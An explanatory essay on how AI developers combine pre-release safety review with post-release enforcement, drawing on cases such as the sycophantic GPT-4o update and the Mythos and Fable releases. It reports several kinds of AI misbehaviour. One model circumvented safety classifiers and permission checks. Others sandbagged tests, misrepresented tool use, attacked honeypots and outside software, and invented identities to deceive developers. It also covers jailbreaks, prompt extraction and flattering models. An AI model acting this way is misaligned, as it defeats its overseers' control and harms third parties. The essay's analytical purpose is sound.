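# Safety Review Before Release and Enforcement After It: What Each Catches and What Each Misses

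## What are pre-release review and reactive enforcement?

An AI developer can limit the harm its products do both before and after release. *Pre-release review* covers all the developer's checks on a model or feature before the public can use it, and the decision whether to launch. *Reactive enforcement* is what the developer does after release in response to the use it observes. The developer may warn a user, close an account, block an output, refer a case to the police, adjust a safeguard or withdraw the new version. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do both.

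Both practices have to deal with general-purpose models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that a model trained on broad data can in principle produce any type of content. Since nobody can write a short list of its intended uses, developers list prohibited uses instead. A *usage policy* (many companies say "acceptable use policy") is the developer's published rules on what customers may not do with its models, and it binds customers through the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers in early 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and that of Writer, a smaller start-up, had 14. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons.

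A usage policy restricts what people may do with a model. Developers use a separate model behaviour policy to set out what the model itself should do or refuse, and they train the model to follow it. The two policies overlap, but a company may well train its chatbot to be polite without forbidding customers to generate rude text.

### One update, from training to a month after launch

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a few million users and has just finished training an update. The new version has a warmer tone and can operate a web browser for the user.

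The company first runs *evaluations*, which are fixed tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, it might send the update two thousand requests that break the usage policy and count how many the model fulfils. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests that include clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations, with AI models grading the answers and people checking the grades.

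A test is *launch-blocking* if failing it stops the release. The company records the results of its other tests but can launch whatever they are. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the company's tests for hallucination and deception were not launch-blocking in spring 2025. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons, several companies have written down the stopping rule in advance. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the common elements of these companies' safety frameworks, including a commitment to halt deployment if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready.

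After the update passes its blocking tests, it goes to *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful results so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. Suppose the testers get the browser tool to open accounts on a forum and fill it with advertising. The company can then train the model further, restrict the tool, launch without it, or delay the launch.

The company restricts the tool. It then runs an A/B test, giving the update to one per cent of its users for a week and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The results look good, so the company decides to launch. For a major new model, it would also publish a *system card*, a document reporting its safety tests.

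A developer can launch through a *staged rollout*, widening access in steps, perhaps from 5% of users to all of them over several days, with the option to halt at any step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected customers on a service the developer hosts, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption.

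From the first day, separate programs called *classifiers* run alongside the chatbot and flag prompts, outputs or accounts that are likely violations. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam, the company can steer the answer by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with the user's message. Anthropic does this automatically, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from responding.

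By the end of the first week, some accounts have triggered the classifiers repeatedly. The company warns their owners and then *bans* those who continue, cutting off their access. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported location, and banned users can appeal. A company can also take milder measures. OpenAI, for example, can stop a user from sharing particular content or can hide a customised chatbot from its store. Organised misuse leads to a fuller investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and then use what they found to improve classifiers and policies.

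In the second week, users discover that the chatbot will write a convincing phishing email if they present it as a scene in a film script. Banning them one by one is slow, so the company makes a *safeguard patch*, which is a change to a live product, such as a new filter or instruction, made to stop a harm already seen. In the fourth week, the company finds that the chatbot's warmer tone now extends to agreeing with nearly everything, including users' plans to stop their medication. An extra instruction helps only a little, so the company carries out a *rollback*, replacing the released version with an earlier one. OpenAI used both remedies on an over-agreeable update in April 2025. It added new instructions late on a Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

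The company had other options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, list caps on prompts per hour, limits on how much text the model can process at once, access for approved customers only, and full shutdown. They expect developers to become less willing to pull a model as other businesses build on it. A chatbot that has been running inside other companies' products for a month is harder to switch off than the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, or Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta withdrew after three days. Few people depended on either when it was withdrawn.

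Nearly everything the company did after launch depended on running the model on its own computers. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights), so anyone can run it outside the developer's control. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey had released their main models this way, with use restrictions attached. But the developer can't read logs or close accounts for a copy on someone else's machine. O'Brien and colleagues call their whole toolkit largely unenforceable for such models, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds that people who download a model can more easily weaken or disable its content filters.

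### What each can observe, what each can act on, and when

Pre-release review covers a sample of requests: those the developer thought of and those the red team tries. Testers can deliberately overrepresent rare requests in this sample, for example by asking for a nerve agent in a thousand different ways in one week, even if a real user would ask once a year.

Enforcement is based on real use, which includes things nobody thought to test. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, give the example of two AI systems interacting. O'Brien and colleagues add harms that take time to develop and abilities that a model gains after launch, when somebody finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. However, the developer of a hosted model mostly sees its own logs. It can see that the chatbot wrote a phishing email, but it probably never learns who opened it. Stein and Dunlop distinguish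 between information about who uses a model, how they use it and what harm follows, and find that even the companies involved hold only part of this information. If another firm has built an app on the model, the developer may not know who the app's users are.

Review and enforcement also differ in what they can change. Review acts on the model and the launch, so its decisions affect all users. When the company restricted the browser tool, honest users lost some of it too. Enforcement can act on only a single account or output. Patches and rollbacks also change the product for all users, but they count as enforcement because the developer makes them in response to use it has observed.

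Review acts before a product reaches the public. Enforcement is often described as acting after the first harm, which is roughly right for bans and rollbacks but less accurate for filters. A classifier that stops an answer halfway through a piece of malware acts after release but, if it works, before the malware exists, while a ban for the same request might arrive when the code is already on someone's computer. How much harm enforcement can prevent therefore depends a good deal on how quickly it follows the misuse.

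### Cases on the border

The one-per-cent trial comes before full launch, but its participants are real users, and anything that goes wrong affects them. It counts as pre-release review as long as the company could still call off the launch because of the results. Once the company has decided to launch and is only widening access, a halt in response to complaints is enforcement. The same test applies to the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI said in 2025 it planned to add for some updates, in which users would try a model and give feedback before its release.

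Output filters involve both enforcement and review. Blocking an answer is enforcement, because it responds to what a particular user has just asked for. The developer's work designing and testing the filter beforehand is review. Anthropic, for instance, put a set of its real-time classifiers through automated evaluations and red teaming before release. If a developer doesn't test a filter properly, that is a failure of review, even though it shows up as a failure of enforcement.

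Pre-release review can also lead a developer to build enforcement measures. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A developer that launches on this basis is partly betting that the enforcement will work.

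Pre-release review can also use evidence from deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing identifying details, and having the unreleased model write a new reply in place of the old one. This is still review because no user sees the new reply. Replaying real conversations helps because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently in tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional test sets. Replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it may miss new ways that people use a more capable model.

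A safeguard patch is itself a small release. A company that rushes out a new instruction changes what millions of people receive, and it may not have rerun its evaluations first. O'Brien and colleagues count incremental updates as a source of risk if developers skip the assessment.

### Platform moderation and staged release

Many of the tools of enforcement come from social media. Platforms have long had published rules, buttons for reporting a post, warnings, bans and appeals. They automatically check uploads against databases of known child abuse images before anything appears, but for years they reviewed most other material only after a user had flagged it. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, describe this distinction in legal terms, in which *ex ante* regulation prevents an act and *ex post* regulation punishes it afterwards. They admit that the line blurs. If a platform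 removes a flagged post within minutes, it has acted after the fact but achieved nearly the same result as prevention. One kind of regulation can also lead to the other, as when a court's ruling on a past dispute becomes a rule for later cases.

The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a platform moderates what its users write, while an AI developer also makes the system that writes. *Ex ante* moderation checks a single post before it appears, whereas pre-release review checks a product before anyone has it. A filter that blocks a chatbot's answer is therefore *ex ante* in Chiao and Harel's sense but still part of reactive enforcement.

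One example of staged release in AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in four sizes in February 2019. OpenAI first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI gave outside researchers early access during those nine months and monitored public forums. It found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though it warned that it could not easily observe skilled groups such as state-backed ones. Meanwhile, two groups of students replicated the model, and one published its version.

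A staged release is hard to keep to when the last stage is publishing the model's weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model from June 2020, beginning with a private beta. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common. It had prepared for political disinformation but also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs to hinder fake articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps made little difference to violations.

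OpenAI came to call this approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive systems partly to learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts it with the handling of GPT-2, which it now describes as "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputes that history, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, as The Decoder reported. The 2019 report supports him on at least one point, since OpenAI staggered the release of the four model sizes so that findings from the smaller models could inform its handling of the larger ones.

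## What does pre-release review catch?

In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had released the over-agreeable ChatGPT update. It listed the checks a new version went through and said which could stop a launch.

### The steps of a review

OpenAI began its list with *offline evaluations*, which involve no users. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff who knew OpenAI's written standard for model behaviour well also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions they called "vibe checks". They looked for problems that automated tests might miss.

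The safety evaluations checked whether the model met a minimum standard. Most simulated a malicious user trying to do direct harm, though staff also tested how the model answered questions about suicide and health. If a model might be among the most capable yet built, OpenAI added tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reserved internal and external red teaming for those models and for risky new products, so an ordinary update could reach the public after fewer checks than a new flagship model. The A/B test came last and measured, among other things, which of two answers users preferred.

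Of these checks, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, and it listed the severe-risk tests and red teaming under the same heading. It weighed offline scores, staff impressions and user ratings when deciding whether to launch, which is how it came to release the over-agreeable update despite some testers' doubts. OpenAI then promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues too, even if its only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions. This is harder than blocking on misuse, where testers can check whether a model explains how to build a bomb, because there is no agreed level of flattery that should stop a launch.

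Reviews in 2026 cover more topics than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and its capabilities. Anthropic tests several *snapshots* (copies of the model saved at different points in training) so it can see a trend before the final version exists.

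Anthropic also monitors the model while its staff use it, which can reveal behaviour too rare for a fixed test to catch. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

A model can be released despite several poor results in review. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. It did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered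 this result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets.

Anthropic released the model anyway. That may well have been reasonable, since the safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. But outsiders can learn little about the review from scores like these unless the developer also says what score would have stopped the launch.

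### Testers from outside

Anthropic ran most of those tests itself. Outside testers can check a developer's conclusions and may think of things its staff did not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try realistic tasks from their field. For GPT-5, outsiders tested the model's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

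The testers received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Some could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps to expose *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Sandbagging may look like ordinary failure to testers who see only the final answer.

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay them regardless of their results. They can tell OpenAI immediately if they find something alarming in an unreleased model, but OpenAI must review their findings and approve them in writing before they can publish. OpenAI says this review is to check confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports under these terms, but it also gives OpenAI a say in what the public learns. Until January 2025, individual researchers could also apply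 through OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* to try its next models and build new tests.

OpenAI gives no test durations for GPT-5, but it describes a process of several weeks for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Because anyone could retrain that model after release, OpenAI first retrained it to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so they reviewed the methods and evidence instead. They found gaps that mattered to the launch decision, and OpenAI addressed them, changed its retraining process and recorded which recommendations it had adopted. The review thus caught weaknesses in the testing, which OpenAI fixed before launch. This is very valuable for a model that the developer can't recall, but several weeks is a long time for a company in a hurry to launch.

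Many outside testers also get a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A *helpful-only* model answers any request, including harmful ones, so testing it shows what the model could do if someone got past its protections. Testing the ordinary version shows how well those protections work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers need both results, because a model can look safe either because it knows little that is dangerous or because it refuses to share what it knows. If it knows little, the tests don't show whether its safeguards would hold in a more capable successor. If it knows a great deal but refuses to share it, a single successful attack could release all of that knowledge.

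They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
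| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 scored similarly to GPT-4o on knowledge and to the two weaker models on refusals. Reviewers need both results to see that o1's safety depended on its safeguards and that GPT-4o's safeguards were failing. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the chemistry questions are only a rough measure of what a weapon-maker would need.

Tests on a helpful-only model can also understate what the model can do. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused harmful biology tasks or underperformed on them, though the company did not think this affected its conclusions.

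Government institutes do some of this work, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bowen and colleagues want such institutes to have access, under strict security, to models without safeguards, so that someone other than the developer can verify the developer's claims. In practice, the developer can refuse access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the model as Anthropic's first to be evaluated before release without the UK institute. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. Anthropic's gap may have been short, because the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, includes a section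 on testing by the UK institute.

### One model, two releases

Pre-release review can change what the public gets, as Anthropic's Mythos models show. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos but said it could not share the model with the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reported that the company released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party summary of the system card, when the cyber and biology safeguards flagged a query, Fable automatically passed it to an older, less capable Opus model, which could still answer the user.

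Anthropic has kept this arrangement, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those areas. A hospital researcher studying a virus may get help from Mythos that Fable would refuse, provided that Anthropic has approved the organisation. Anthropic doesn't have to apply the same safeguards to that researcher and an anonymous stranger, but the arrangement depends on how well applicants are vetted.

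The best-documented earlier delay at another developer is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 to be withheld from the public entirely at first. OpenAI had a general worry about what people might do with fluent machine-written text, whereas Mythos, by Mowshowitz's account, could supply attackers with previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Pre-release testing can provide a specific reason like this for holding a model back, which is easier to defend than a general fear and easier to address with a targeted safeguard.

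Anthropic didn't get the settings right the first time. Soon after the June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a *jailbreak* (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) prompted US export controls, and both models went offline. They were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

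Fable 5's biology safeguards had been too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, mainly to stop refusing harmless requests, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. So the review had identified the right subjects to restrict, but Anthropic needed experience with real users to find out where the limits should be.

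### The biology thresholds

The biology safeguards are tied to two thresholds defined in Anthropic's safety policy. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. A model has *CB-2* capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

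Anthropic can still release a model that crosses CB-1, but it applies extra protections. These include real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says nobody can be fully confident where the threshold lies. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 the company considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, where human experts averaged 0.22. The exact scores matter less because the protections for this level were already in place.

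The decision about CB-2 is harder and rests mostly on human judgement. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

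In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for up to 16 hours on the defensive problem of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the general biologists' plans from those of the plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This looks a lot like a model substituting for expertise, which is what CB-2 is about.

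Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The model had few new ideas, made errors of scale, and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them forward. If that pattern holds, the model is most useful to people who already have some of the expertise considered scarce under CB-2.

Anthropic had been less sure about Mythos 5 in June. It called its CB-2 decision on that model "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier ones, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Doubt about the review's result led Anthropic to add restrictions on dual-use biology to Mythos 5, although the model had not crossed the threshold, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1.

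By November the scores had risen again. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 without Opus 5.5, although no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2. But he wanted to know what number would have been high enough, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

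His first complaint seems fair. Anthropic sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the novel weapons threshold among the company's recent policy changes. An outsider can follow the reasoning but would struggle to predict the next decision from it.

### Misuse across model classes

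There is little direct evidence on whether pre-release review reduces harm. One piece comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of *distillation* (training another model on a stronger model's outputs), which involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. WDBO reported that Anthropic described this case as a covert, industrial-scale campaign. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if strict safeguards deter or block misuse.

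But for most of the period hardly anyone could have misused these models. The public had no access to Mythos and could use Fable 5 for little more than two of the nine months, since it came out in June, went offline and returned around the start of July. Investigators also need time to notice and understand an operation, so some misuse from the summer might appear only in a later report.

Cost probably matters too. Mowshowitz found Fable slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8 (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*) and mentions its relatively low adoption (*Anthropic Risk Report*). A model with fewer users overall will have fewer criminal users. The price would not have deterred everyone in the misuse report, however, since some attackers were using stolen access keys that somebody else was paying for.

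Restricted access may be the main reason no spy or fraudster turned up on Mythos. Anthropic restricted access because of what its review had found, so this explanation counts in favour of review, at least for Mythos. It can't explain the absence of cases on Fable, which anyone could use.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It selected the cases as its most notable and novel, so a model's absence from them doesn't prove that nobody misused it. But in the section on hacking, the company reports finding no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It could also look for misuse of these models more easily than it can with some others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Anthropic keeps all their prompts and answers for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts had promised no retention. Someone could still have escaped detection, for example by dividing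 a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, but undetected misuse seems a weaker explanation than newness.

Even a clean comparison would be between stricter and looser safeguards, not between reviewed and unreviewed models, because Anthropic also reviewed Opus 5 before release and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. The attackers were evidently managing with the looser safeguards. If Fable's stricter safeguards simply led them to stay with Opus, they worked without making the victims any better off.

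The distillation case fits this reading. A distiller wants outputs from the strongest model available and can get many of them by asking ordinary questions that no biology or cyber classifier would block.

The finding is weak evidence that the stricter safeguards work. A better test would compare rates of attempted and successful misuse on Fable and Opus over the same months, adjusted for how much people used each model.

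### Why prevented harms are hard to see

When a developer bans an account, it can count the ban and describe what the user did. If testers find a weakness and the developer fixes it before launch, there is no misuse to count or describe. To estimate the harm avoided, someone would have to know how many people would have discovered the weakness, how many of them would have used it, and whether they would have managed just as well with another tool.

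A developer can measure something narrower by running the same attack before and after a fix. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier comes from this kind of test. That fix came after release, but testers can make the same comparison before a launch. The result shows how well the fix stops a known attack, but not how many people would have tried it.

OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 during its staged release. The delay may have kept the model from people who would have abused it, or the model may never have been dangerous, as Mowshowitz now thinks. The lack of observed misuse does little to show which is right, because both explanations predict it.

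Developers also have reasons not to publicise their successes. The details of a fixed weakness could help someone attack another model that still has it, and outside testers may need permission to publish. A decision not to release a model can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic's August risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests Anthropic might have built it for specialised internal work, or might consider it too capable or dangerous to release, but outsiders can't tell which.

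## What does pre-release review miss, and why?

Harm that pre-release review misses usually comes to light because users run into it, while the harm it prevents leaves little trace. The best-documented example of a miss is the over-agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

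### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had trained it partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are useful, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them.

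OpenAI changed other things at the same time, including memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

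None of this appeared in the test results. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI picked a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to try on some of its users. One candidate, which staff came to call HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Its offline evaluations generally looked good too.

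The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test record. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning, not just vague unease.

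OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so testers had no score to weigh against the good results. The company launched the model because users in the trial had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

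The system prompt may have been part of the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. In his version, the earlier prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, OpenAI's system prompt encouraged the same behavior as the new reward signal.

The rollback didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a late-March version that staff called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. So its review had probably missed sycophancy at least twice, and the company withdrew only the version that was sycophantic enough to cause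 an outcry.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first account, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, train its models away from sycophancy, let more people test updates before launch and offer a choice of personalities. In the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testers more say in launch decisions, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These promises were in addition to its commitment to block launches over personality and other behaviour problems.

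The promise about sycophancy tests is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives results for a fixed set of messages that resemble real use and could draw out a bad reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast version than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

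This is a large improvement, but the figures are OpenAI's own, and the company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. Training a model to lower a score usually lowers it, so the measurements on real conversations are better evidence than the fixed test. However, if OpenAI scored both the same way, any problem the scoring missed would be missed in both. OpenAI also didn't state what score would have led it to hold GPT-5 back, so it is hard to tell whether the new test could have blocked the launch.

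Evidence of launch-blocking tests is clearer for behaviours other than flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI did this because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone.

### Harms without a test

By 2025, OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it that ran before every launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy. The company also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made them part of its release process.

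OpenAI took even longer to add a test for emotional reliance. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tried the company's technology on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

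Other failures are harder to foresee. GPT-5.1 developed a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which it used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI later found that replaying real conversations through the unreleased model, and having an automated auditor look for anything odd, would have exposed the behaviour before launch. More recently, OpenAI said its existing tests had not captured the unwanted behaviour of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

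Developers often write a new test after an incident. OpenAI built one for Astra after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a *honeypot*, a vulnerable system outside the assignment from which the model could steal the answer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never attacked it.

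The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a similar test, using simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would attack outside software projects to make progress. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In some runs it invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. Astra had no failures in OpenAI's own honeypot test, but OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks because the test involved only two planted services.

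### A good metric against a bad feeling

OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update was not independent of the model's training. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, and the trial measured those ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three, whether or not its advice was good. The offline evaluations could not correct the error because they did not cover sycophancy properly, so only the hands-on testers could have caught it.

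A company may have good reason to trust quantitative results despite testers' concerns. Testers may dislike a new tone because they are used to the old one, and a company that stopped every time someone felt uneasy would rarely release anything. Even experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the raters agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

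However, instead of launching or abandoning the update, OpenAI could have held it for a few days and measured the problem the testers had complained about. For example, staff could have sent several hundred bad business plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each version praised them. This test would have taken little effort, and a clear difference would have given the testers quantitative evidence for their complaint. The test might also have revealed that GG was already too agreeable.

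OpenAI drew the right lesson from the case when it promised to act on testers' impressions, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise, because they seldom hear when a tester's doubts delay a launch.

### Long conversations and memory

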